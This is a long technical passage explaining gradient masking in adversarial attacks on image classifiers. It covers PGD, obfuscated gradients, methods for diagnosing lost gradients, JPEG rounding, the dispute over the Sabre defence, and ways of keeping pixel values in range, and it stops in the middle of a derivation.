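# Gradient masking and non-differentiable pixel operations in adversarial attacks

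## Gradient-based attacks and what gradient masking means

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers measure how well a model resists such changes by attacking it. The most common attacks compute the gradient, which is how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel, then move the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives useless directions even though adversarial examples exist. The attack fails and the model gets a good score, but an attacker who finds the right directions another way can still fool it.

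### From pixels to a gradient

A digital image usually stores each colour value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255. Software divides these by 255 before the image enters a network, so values run from 0 to 1 and one grey level equals 1/255, about 0.004. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives a list x of 3,072 numbers.

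The classifier computes one raw score per class from x, the logits z₁ … z_K. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the model predicts the most probable class. A loss function then measures how badly the output fits the correct class y as a single number. The usual loss is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, which is near 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1 and about 4.6 when it gives that class 1%.

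The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 derivatives, one for each colour value. If a value has derivative 2, raising it by 0.001 raises the loss by roughly 0.002. Training a network uses derivatives with respect to its weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. If the model computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), then

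dL/dx = L′ · f₃′ · f₂′ · f₁′

with each derivative taken at the value that actually reached that step. Suppose the four factors are 0.5, 4, 0.2 and 1. The product is 0.4, and the attacker knows which way to push. Now let f₁ round its input. A rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so f₁′ = 0, and the product is 0 whatever the other three factors are. In a real network the factors are matrices, and a zero only blocks the paths that run through it, but a rounding step applied to every pixel at the entrance blocks all of them.

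*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a clear example of this. (CLEVER estimates robustness from sampled gradients.) The staircase function h(x) = ceil(255x)/255 can be put in front of any vulnerable model to reduce its input precision to 8 bits. The new model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, but it is exactly as easy to fool with 8-bit images as the original, because such images, including adversarial ones, pass through the staircase unchanged.

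### Gradient sign and projected gradient descent

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny input changes matter. If a score is a weighted sum w·x, then adding a change η to x shifts the score by w·η. When no entry of η may exceed ε in magnitude, η = ε · sign(w) gives the largest increase, which equals εmn for n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 0.96, although each input value contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

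Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the gradient to play the part of w. That gives the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The perturbation limit ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. Here is the step at ε = 8/255, in grey levels, for four colour values, followed by the clipping that keeps the image valid:

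| Value before | Derivative of the loss | Value after the step | Value after clipping to 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.03 | 128 | 128 |
| 120 | −0.0004 | 112 | 112 |
| 251 | +0.01 | 259 | 255 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Taking the sign of the derivative discards its size, so a small derivative moves a pixel as far as a large one, but a derivative of exactly zero doesn't move it at all. If every derivative is zero, the "attacked" image is the original image, and the model's accuracy under attack equals its ordinary accuracy.

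One step trusts the gradient over the whole distance ε, and the loss may bend on the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point x⁰ within ε of the original image x.
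2. Run the model on the current image xᵗ and backpropagate to get the gradient g of the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the sign: xᵗ + α · sign(g).
4. Project: bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside 0 to 1 back into that range.
5. Repeat from 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

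On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with ε = 8 grey levels and seven steps of 2. Take a value that was 120 in the original, starts at 117 and has a positive derivative throughout. It goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would reach 129, so the projection returns it to 128, and the seventh step ends there too. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.)

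Both attacks need access to the model's internals, so they belong to the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume the attacker knows everything except the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time, and the attacker still knows their distribution. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is public. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly reasons that white-box attacks test a system against the worst case.

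### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so the same model can have different robust accuracies under different attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported that one CIFAR-10 network, with the same weights throughout, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

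Robustness evaluations aim to measure the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists within ε. A successful attack proves that one exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because it has tried only a few points in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Measured robust accuracy counts both the inputs that are truly safe and those where the attack missed an adversarial example, so it can only equal or exceed the true figure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) likewise points out that when a claim of robustness rests on a failed attack, a stronger attack might still find an adversarial example.

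*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss, averaged over the data, minus the loss that the attack achieves. One denoising defence for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, scored 75% under its original evaluation at ε = 2 grey levels, but 0% when Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradient. They suggest asking whether an evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if the model had them, which is often easier to answer than whether the model has them.

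*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) checked published robustness figures by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy fell more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure. One model for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero, while a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry's group lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The lower figure is still an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy, but it has held up against several kinds of attack.

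Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One digit classifier in Croce and Hein's collection had such a proof, which guaranteed at least 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Most models have no such proof, so estimates of their robustness depend entirely on the quality of the attack.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

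Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) coined the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The label stays constant until a different training image becomes the closest, so it has no useful gradient. Adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often still fool the original.

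Papernot and colleagues also measured the effect on a classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked with ε = 0.3. Examples computed from the classifier's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time. They then trained a substitute network to imitate the classifier's answers, and examples computed on the substitute fooled the original 38.54% of the time. The classifier was still vulnerable, but its own gradient did not point in the vulnerable directions. When they raised the training ε to 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, which they took as real resistance. The evidence for resistance is weaker than the evidence for masking because it comes only from one-step attacks.

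Later definitions are more exact about what makes a gradient "useful". *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a defence as masking gradients when following the gradient from an image does not lead towards the nearest adversarial examples. This excludes models that have no adversarial examples within ε, whose gradients cannot lead to one within that distance.

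Gradient masking can arise by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes unintentional masking in its definition, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may depend on masking despite its designers' best efforts to avoid it. This is plausible because a designer who keeps any change that raises the score under PGD will keep changes that break PGD as readily as changes that remove adversarial examples.

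Athalye and colleagues separated out one part of this. A network can learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way. In other cases the construction of the defence makes masking inevitable, and for those they introduced the term obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because an operation has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Example: a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight levels before classifying.
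- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices at test time. Example: a defence resizes the image by a random amount on every run.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Example: a defence cleans the image with 200 passes through another network. If each pass multiplies the gradient by 0.9, what remains is less than a billionth; at 1.1 per pass it grows almost 200 million times.

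### Zero, wrong, noisy and tiny gradients

Those three kinds classify defences by what causes the masking. Someone trying to repair an attack also needs to know what is wrong with the gradient itself, which the cause does not always determine. A shattered gradient, for example, may be zero, or it may have a plausible but incorrect value.

A gradient of exactly zero gives an attacker no information about how to change the input, and scaling it or averaging many copies still produces zero. The attacker has to get a derivative from another source. For example, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real operation in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass.

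Wrong gradients are harder to notice, because the pixels move and the attack appears to work normally. The image model in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes a discrete choice when it runs forwards but takes its gradient from a soft version of that choice, which matches the real computation poorly. The evaluation therefore adds an attack that uses no gradients and reports the lowest accuracy over all attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, records another case in defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The pipelines computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and the remedy was to differentiate those steps correctly, because an attack with more iterations or averaging would still have followed the wrong direction.

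A noisy gradient may be correct for the random draw used to compute it but useless for the next one. Averaging over many draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), helps here but may not be enough. The 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" plotted the defence's loss surface and found many spikes. In that evaluation, fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained, which can still trap an attack.

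Tiny gradients are unusual because their direction may be entirely correct. Their size does not affect PGD with the sign function, since the sign of 10⁻³⁰ is still 1. But if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the direction is lost. Croce and Hein show that cross-entropy causes this when a model is extremely confident, because every term in the gradient contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. The attacker sees the same zero gradient as with the staircase, but here every operation has a derivative, so supplying a substitute does not help. The attacker has to rescale the logits or change the loss before the rounding happens.

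### The 2018 survey

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the limits that each paper had set. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh. The survey also listed five warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one.

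One of the two exceptions was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which generates PGD examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The attacks did not push the network's accuracy below what the paper had claimed, and it kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.031. The other was a related method, cascade adversarial training, which kept 15% at half that limit. It did not mask its gradients, but its robustness was low, and its paper had claimed only slightly higher accuracy.

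The survey is now dated, but the pattern it found has continued. According to NIST, researchers keep publishing defences tested on relatively weak attacks, and stronger attacks then break them. NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification as three approaches that have proved resilient. *Auto-ART* lists gradient masking as an evolving problem, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

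## Finding the step where the gradient is lost

A failed attack doesn't show which operation made the gradient unusable. Finding that operation takes three checks: listing every operation with its derivative, measuring the gradient after each one, and comparing the result with how the loss actually changes when the pixels change. All three take much less computation than a full attack and should be done before it.

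### Derivatives of the common operations

The list should cover every step between the stored image and the loss, including those people don't usually think of as part of the model. A typical pipeline reads 8-bit integers, divides them by 255, resizes the picture, clips it, applies the defence's own preprocessing, normalises each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, runs the network and computes the loss. The point where the attacker's change enters also matters. If a real attacker can only alter the file, but the evaluation adds the change after the resizing, the gradient will look normal but the attack won't test what the real attacker can do.

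| Operation | Derivative | What backpropagation returns |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 255, normalise | A constant | The constant |
| Clip to 0–1 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | The same |
| Round, floor, ceiling | 0 except at the jumps | 0 |
| Convert to an integer type | 0 except at the jumps | Nothing: the graph is cut |
| Resize inside the framework | The weight of each input pixel | The weights |
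| Resize with an image library | The same weights | Nothing: the graph is cut |
| Sign, comparison with a threshold | 0 except at the jump | 0 |
| Argmax (position of the largest value) | 0 except where the winner changes | Nothing: the output is an integer |

The "graph" is the record of operations that a machine-learning framework keeps during the forward pass and retraces to compute derivatives. The framework cannot differentiate through an operation missing from this record, even if the operation is mathematically differentiable. For example, resizing an image to half its width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block gives every input pixel a derivative of 0.25, but if an external image library does the averaging, the graph does not record it.

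PyTorch, a widely used framework, keeps its derivative rules in one text file. In Debian's copy for version 1.13, *derivatives.yaml*, floor and ceiling have a gradient of zero, and *Torch.round() gradient*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, shows the same for rounding. Building the rounding from operations with nonzero derivatives doesn't help. For a positive x, subtracting the fractional part gives the same result as floor, but PyTorch gives the fractional part a derivative of 1, so backpropagation computes 1 − 1 = 0.

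PyTorch also has an operation called fake quantisation, for training networks that will later run at low precision. It rounds in the forward pass, but its backward rule passes the gradient on wherever the value lies inside the allowed range. Two pipelines can therefore produce identical images but have different gradients, so the list has to name the exact function rather than just "rounding".

The derivative of clipping doesn't exist at the limits, where the slope changes from 1 to 0. According to a comment in Debian's copy, PyTorch returns 1 there because a gradient at the limits has proved helpful in practice. Black and white pixels sit exactly on these limits, so with a derivative of 0, an attacker could never brighten a pure black background by following the gradient. For convex functions, PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* says the general rule is to use the smallest valid slope, which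 is 0 for the rectifier max(x, 0) at x = 0. But clipping from below at 0 has a derivative of 1 at that point, even though it is mathematically the same function.

A zero gradient is sometimes correct. Halving an image's width and height with nearest-neighbour resizing discards 75% of the pixels, so their derivatives are zero. Those pixels have no influence on the output, and repairing the gradient would not make them useful to an attacker.

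### Missing gradients and zero gradients

A cut graph and a flat function need different repairs. TensorFlow is another major framework, and its guide *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* describes what happens when the record of the calculation breaks. If part of the calculation happens outside TensorFlow, such as taking an average in the numerical library NumPy, the framework returns "None" instead of a gradient. Integer types have the same effect. So do objects that store a state, because TensorFlow can read the stored value but not the calculation that produced it. A decimal-valued operation raises an error if nobody has programmed its derivative. The guide's example is a contrast adjustment, which could have a derivative but has none in the code.

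When a gradient is missing, an error is the best outcome because the evaluator is sure to notice it. The worst outcome is for the code to replace the missing gradient ("None") with zero. TensorFlow has an option that does this, and attack code can do the same. PGD then runs to the end without moving the input from its random start, and the measured robust accuracy is high. An evaluator should switch such options off while checking for lost gradients.

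The graph can also break without any unusual operation. TensorFlow tracks a model's trainable variables by default, but an input image is usually a plain array of numbers, so the attack code has to turn on tracking for it. In PyTorch, the usual causes are the "no-grad" and "inference" modes, which speed up ordinary predictions by not recording the graph. A researcher who builds a defence may put its preprocessing inside one of these modes for good reasons, then forget this when writing the attack. PyTorch's documentation warns against confusing these modes with "evaluation mode", which changes how certain layers behave but doesn't affect recording. An attack on a trained model normally needs evaluation mode on and the other two off.

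### Measuring the gradient after each step

Reading code will miss some faults, so the next check is to measure the gradient. Frameworks can report it at every intermediate result between the loss and the pixels. An example in TensorFlow's guide squares x = 3 to get y = 9, then squares y to get z. The gradient of z with respect to y is 18. Multiplying that by 6, the gradient of y with respect to x, gives 108, the gradient of z with respect to x.

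Two numbers per step are enough to start with, the gradient's norm (the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives) and the share of derivatives that are not zero. For example, a pipeline might clip a picture of four values, 0.5, 1.02, −0.01 and 0.8, to the range 0 to 1 and then round them to grey levels. The loss might have derivatives 2, −1, 3 and 0.5 with respect to the four values that enter the classifier.

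| Where the gradient is measured | With rounding: norm, non-zero share | Without rounding: norm, non-zero share |
|---|---|---|
| At the classifier's input | 3.77, 100% | 3.77, 100% |
| Between clipping and rounding | 0, 0% | 3.77, 100% |
| Before clipping | 0, 0% | 2.06, 50% |

The evaluator traces the gradient from the loss back towards the pixels, and the faulty operation lies between the last good measurement and the first bad one. In this example, rounding removes the whole gradient, but even if the rounding were repaired, clipping would still remove the gradient for two of the four pixels. The evaluator has to repeat the trace after each repair, because once the gradient is completely lost, the trace cannot reveal faults closer to the pixels.

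If the gradient is already zero at the logits, the pixel operations aren't the cause. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, found zero gradients in two trained networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Low precision can also produce zeros further back. Half-precision (16-bit) numbers cannot represent nonzero values much smaller than 6 × 10⁻⁸. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) kept one part of its image model in 32-bit arithmetic because that part's gradients otherwise fell below this limit. If the zeros disappear when the trace is repeated at higher precision, they came from low precision and not from a flat operation.

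### Comparing with finite differences

A gradient can be non-zero everywhere and still be wrong, which no measurement of its size will reveal. The independent test is to change the input a little and watch the output. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes the built-in version, which uses the central difference:

slope ≈ [L(x + h) − L(x − h)] / 2h

Testing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture this way takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 runs of the model. PyTorch's fast version needs only two. It picks a random direction u of length 1, runs the model on the picture shifted by h along u and by h the opposite way, and compares the measured slope with g·u, where g is the gradient from backpropagation. If the defence makes random choices, both runs must use the same ones, or the test will measure the randomness.

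Even without rounding, too small a step size h can leave the computed loss unchanged. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 1 differ by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the loss is near 1 and the derivative is 0.01, a step of 10⁻⁶ should change the loss by 2 × 10⁻⁸ between the two runs, which is too small to register. PyTorch sets the defaults of its gradient check for double precision and warns that the check will probably fail with anything less. In a forum thread, *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, the advice for single precision is to raise the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, though one user found that only 10⁻² worked.

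Rounding to 8 bits complicates this, because a step of 10⁻³ is only about a quarter of a grey level. These are the slopes that the central difference gives at a pixel value that comes straight from an 8-bit file, such as 120/255:

| Step h | Slope through round(255x)/255 | Slope through floor(255x)/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 1/255 (one grey level) | 1 | 1 |

A stored value sits in the middle of a flat stretch of the rounding function, so small steps in either direction change nothing and the slope is zero. The same value sits on a jump of the floor function, so even the smallest step down lowers the output by a whole grey level, and dividing that change by 2h gives a very large slope when h is small. Both results are correct, but neither helps an attacker, who can only save whole grey levels. At h = 1/255 both functions have a slope of 1, because raising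 the pixel by one level raises the output by one level.

So the evaluator should measure with two step sizes. A small step, with the rounding temporarily removed or the values kept away from the jumps, tests whether the derivative code is correct. A step of one or more whole levels tests whether the loss responds to changes an attacker could make. According to PyTorch's documentation, its own check may fail where the function isn't differentiable, even when neither number is wrong, and the table shows how this can happen.

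PyTorch's random direction is a poor choice for the larger step. A direction of length 1 spread over 3,072 values moves each of them by about h/55, so with h at one grey level, hardly any pixel would cross a rounding boundary. Moving every pixel up or down by the full h works better. The most informative pattern is sign(g), because it is the step PGD will take, and the predicted slope is then the sum of the absolute derivatives. If the loss falls along sign(g), the gradient points the wrong way. When g is zero, sign(g) gives no direction, so the test has to use several random patterns instead.

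For coarser rounding, the test step h should increase with the spacing between levels, but only up to the perturbation limit ε, even though many pixels won't respond to a step that small. For example, rounding to eight evenly spaced levels puts them about 36 grey levels apart. If ε is 8 grey levels, an attacker can push a pixel across a rounding boundary only if it starts within 8 grey levels of one, which is true of about 44% of pixel values if they are spread evenly.

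Taken together, the measurements point to different faults:

| Backpropagation | Small step | Step of whole levels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Loss changes | A flat operation such as rounding |
| 0 or missing | Loss changes | Loss changes | A cut graph, or gradients too small for the number format |
| Not 0 | Agrees | Opposite sign | A function whose local slope misleads |
| Not 0 | 0 | Agrees | A stand-in derivative that works |
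| Not 0 | Disagrees | Disagrees | A wrong derivative or a poor stand-in |
| 0 | 0 | No change | A saturated loss, or a model that really does not respond |

The last row is the only one compatible with robustness, though it doesn't prove it.

### What JPEG does to the gradient

In JPEG compression, rounding blocks the gradient even though the steps before it are linear and have constant derivatives. The encoder converts the colours, subtracts 128, splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 frequency coefficients, from slow changes across the block to fine detail. It then divides each coefficient by an entry in a quality table and rounds the result. A coefficient of 37 with a table entry of 16 gives 2.31, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies it back to 32. A coefficient of 38 also comes out as 32, so the derivative is zero. Table entries are larger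 for fine detail and for lower quality settings.

Fardin and colleagues measured the effect while developing small changes to face photographs, meant to stop an image generator from learning the face. The changes have to survive the compression that social networks apply. They compared ordinary JPEG with a version that uses a straight-through estimator (STE), which rounds in the forward pass but treats the rounding as the identity in the backward pass.

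| JPEG quality setting | Ordinary rounding: norm, non-zero share | Straight-through: norm, non-zero share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0, 0% | about 10⁹, 100% |
| 75 | 0, 0% | about 10⁷, 100% |
| 50 | 0, 0% | about 10⁴, 100% |

The zeros follow from the derivative of rounding, so the experiment's small size (four face pictures) hardly matters for them. Fardin and colleagues call the gradients in the right-hand column informative and attribute the drop in their norm to heavier quantisation. But in their formula the layer divides each coefficient by the table entry, lets the gradient through the rounding unchanged, and multiplies by the same entry, so the two factors cancel. The colour conversion and the frequency transform also cancel against their inverses in the decoder. Apart from any clipping, the derivative of the whole JPEG layer is therefore the identity at every quality setting. The drop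 from 10⁹ to 10⁴ must then come from the network behind the layer, which receives a different picture at each setting.

A backward pass that ignored JPEG altogether would therefore also score 100%. The non-zero share shows that the gradient gets through, but not that its direction is useful. The paper does have some evidence for the direction, since its measure of how much of the added change survives compression rose from about 35% for an unprotected baseline to 91.3%. However, the method also averaged over random compression settings and lowered the quality gradually, and Fardin and colleagues have not yet run an experiment that separates the effect of the straight-through step from the effects of these two techniques.

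### Four versions of Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defence in which almost every fault described so far turned up, one after another. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the defence by changing one line of the released code. Diallo and Patras changed the code, Carlini broke it again, and the cycle repeated.

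Sabre's published results already looked wrong. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini points out that Sabre's paper claimed over 60% accuracy at ε = 0.5 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With changes that large, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and with ten digits no classifier can get more than about 10% of identical images right. In one setting, the paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%), so the attack was weaker than leaving the images unchanged, which an attacker can always do.

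In the original code, the attack used BPDA on Sabre's filter, treating the filter as the identity function on the backward pass. This approximation wasn't needed, because the filter had a useful derivative of its own. When Carlini removed the approximation and had the framework differentiate the filter itself, accuracy fell to 0%.

Using the identity in place of a filter's derivative can hide a good gradient. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the loss has derivatives of +3 and −1 with respect to the two filtered values. With the identity, the attack raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. The average doesn't change, so the loss doesn't change either. The true derivative is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for both pixels. An attack that uses it raises both by ε, and the loss goes up by 2ε. Both gradients are non-zero at every pixel, so only a comparison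 with finite differences would distinguish the two gradients.

**The "differentiable" rounding function sloped the wrong way.** Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and supplied a version with an extra rounding step. In the code in Carlini's post, ε determines how coarse the rounding is. At ε = 0.3, pixels are rounded to zero decimal places, so each becomes 0 or 1. At ε = 8/255, they are rounded to one decimal place. The code uses a custom rounding function called "diff_round", short for differentiable rounding. Its slope works out to minus a constant defined in the code almost everywhere.

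The function round(x) − 0.1 · (x − round(x)) approximates rounding but slopes downwards between jumps. Between 2.5 and 3.5 it falls from 3.05 to 2.95, and at 3.5 it jumps to 4.05. Over longer distances it rises by 1 for every unit of x, but the rise happens entirely in the jumps, and the derivative is −0.1 everywhere else. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by −0.1, which reverses every sign, so PGD moves each pixel in the direction that helps the classifier.

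This function is differentiable almost everywhere, its gradient is non-zero, and a finite-difference test with a small step would confirm the derivative. A step of one whole rounding level would instead give a slope of +1, showing that the derivative is misleading over that distance. Differentiability only describes a function's behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a point, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradient is useful over the distance an attack moves. Carlini wrapped the rounding in the same identity approximation that had been a mistake in the first version. It was the right choice here because the identity has the same slope of +1 that the rounding has over whole levels, and robust accuracy dropped below the baseline.

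**Rounding to eight levels.** In late May 2024, three weeks after Carlini's paper came out, the defense's authors supplied a third version with about 300 lines changed. It rounded the image to eight levels, which made the gradient zero. Accuracy under attack appeared to be 90%, but only because the attack had no gradient to follow. Carlini commented out the rounding line while computing the attack, then restored it to test the finished images, and accuracy was 0%.

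Against a fourth version, Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's step, and accuracy fell to 4%. A gradient that consistently points the wrong way is as informative as a correct one, because an attacker can use it by flipping the sign. Two runs of the model along sign(g) would probably have shown the problem before a full attack.

Diallo and Patras disputed some of this, though their answers are reported by Carlini, who is a party to the argument. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the defence removing noise from its inputs. That may be true of the filter, but the attack was still inadequate, because unmodified images would have fooled the model more often. They also said that they had left the added component out of the paper for lack of space and that it was not essential to the method. Carlini accepts that code tidied up for release can have bugs, but argues that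 the paper should have described the component if the defence needs it, and that the component can't explain why the original broke if the defence doesn't need it. Diallo and Patras also said that the second version needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for the details six times over six weeks and received them after the criticism was public.

The objection about the missing component seems right, though the delay could have innocent causes. The technical findings don't depend on either side's account of the correspondence. For the first three versions, a single line of code made the difference between the defence appearing robust and being broken.

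## Keeping pixel values in range during the attack

Clipping blocks the gradient only for values outside the range from 0 to 1. A stored image has no such values, so they come only from the attack's own steps, and the attack's designer can choose how to handle them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compares three ways to keep the image in range. The attack can clip the image after every step (projection), let its working values leave the range and clip them inside the objective, or write each pixel as a smooth function that cannot leave the range (change of variables).

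Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong class. It minimises the size of δ plus c · f(x + δ), where f is a loss that falls to 0 once the classifier outputs that class, and the constant c balances the two terms. Earlier attacks used the optimiser L-BFGS-B, which accepts limits on pixel values directly. Most optimisers don't, including Adam, which Carlini and Wagner preferred.

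### Projection and momentum

PGD uses projection. This works well because each step of plain PGD depends only on the current image, which is always valid.

Optimisers with momentum keep a velocity for each pixel, and each step adds the new gradient to a fraction of the old velocity, often 0.9. Projection changes the pixel but not the velocity. Suppose the gradient has pushed a pixel upwards with strength 1 for a long time, so that the velocity has settled at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the projection keeps returning the pixel to 1. If the gradient then reverses to −1, darkening the pixel would help the attack, but the velocity goes to 8, 6.2, 4.6, 3.1, 1.8, 0.6 and finally −0.4. Plain PGD would darken the pixel on the first step after the reversal, but with momentum it stays white for six steps and darkens only on the seventh.

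The cure is to compute the momentum from what the pixel actually did. APGD, the version of PGD that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack, does this. With P for the projection, η for the step size and g for the gradient, it computes

z = P[xᵗ + η · sign(g)]

xᵗ⁺¹ = P[xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)]

The last bracketed term is the previous move after projection. This term is zero for a pixel stuck at 1, so when the gradient reverses, a step of 0.1 moves the pixel to 0.925. Croce and Hein also tested ordinary PGD on 43 models at three step sizes, with and without this kind of momentum. The version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy used momentum.

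*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* instead shrinks both the step size and the momentum as the attack goes on. For a simplified form of its attack, the 2025 paper proves that the gap to the best possible loss falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps. This guarantee requires a concave loss, and a neural network's loss isn't concave. The proof therefore shows that momentum and projection are compatible in principle, but not that the attack will find the best image.

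### Clipping inside the objective

The second method replaces f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). This removes the momentum problem, because the values the optimiser updates are never clipped, but the gradient must now be computed through the clip.

If a pixel at 0.9 takes a step of 0.3, its stored value becomes 1.2, but the network receives the clipped value of 1.0. Lowering the stored value to 1.19 doesn't change the network's input, so the derivative is zero and the attack gets no gradient to move the pixel back, even if the loss would now improve at 0.95. Momentum makes this worse because the stored value keeps rising without any new gradient. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, it rises by 0.27, then 0.243, and ends up near 3.9.

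In Carlini and Wagner's formula, a pixel whose stored value has moved outside the valid range can still return, because the term for the size of δ applies to the unclipped change and keeps pulling the stored value towards the original. An attack with a fixed limit ε has no such term, so the stored value stays out of range.

*TACO* (2024), which designs camouflage textures for trucks, attributes zeroed gradients to clipping after each update. This seems to confuse that method with clipping inside the function being differentiated. An attack that clips after each update computes the next gradient at a valid value and doesn't differentiate through the clip.

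Flat regions also hurt attacks that use no derivatives. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) ran the same evolutionary search twice on CIFAR-10, enforcing ε = 0.05 once by clipping inside the objective and once with a tanh function. Successful attacks took an average of 984 model queries with clipping and 840 with tanh. With clipping, 0.5% of attacks failed, while none failed with tanh. The search compares the losses of many candidate images, and candidates that clip to the same image have the same loss.

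### The tanh change of variables

The third method introduces a free variable w for each pixel and sets

x = ½(tanh w + 1)

The attack can write each pixel value as x = (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w instead of x. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x stays between 0 and 1 for any w and needs no clipping.

The price is a slope that depends on the pixel's brightness. The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, and from the definition tanh w = 2x − 1, so

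dx/dw = ½[1 − (2x − 1)²] = 2x(1 − x)

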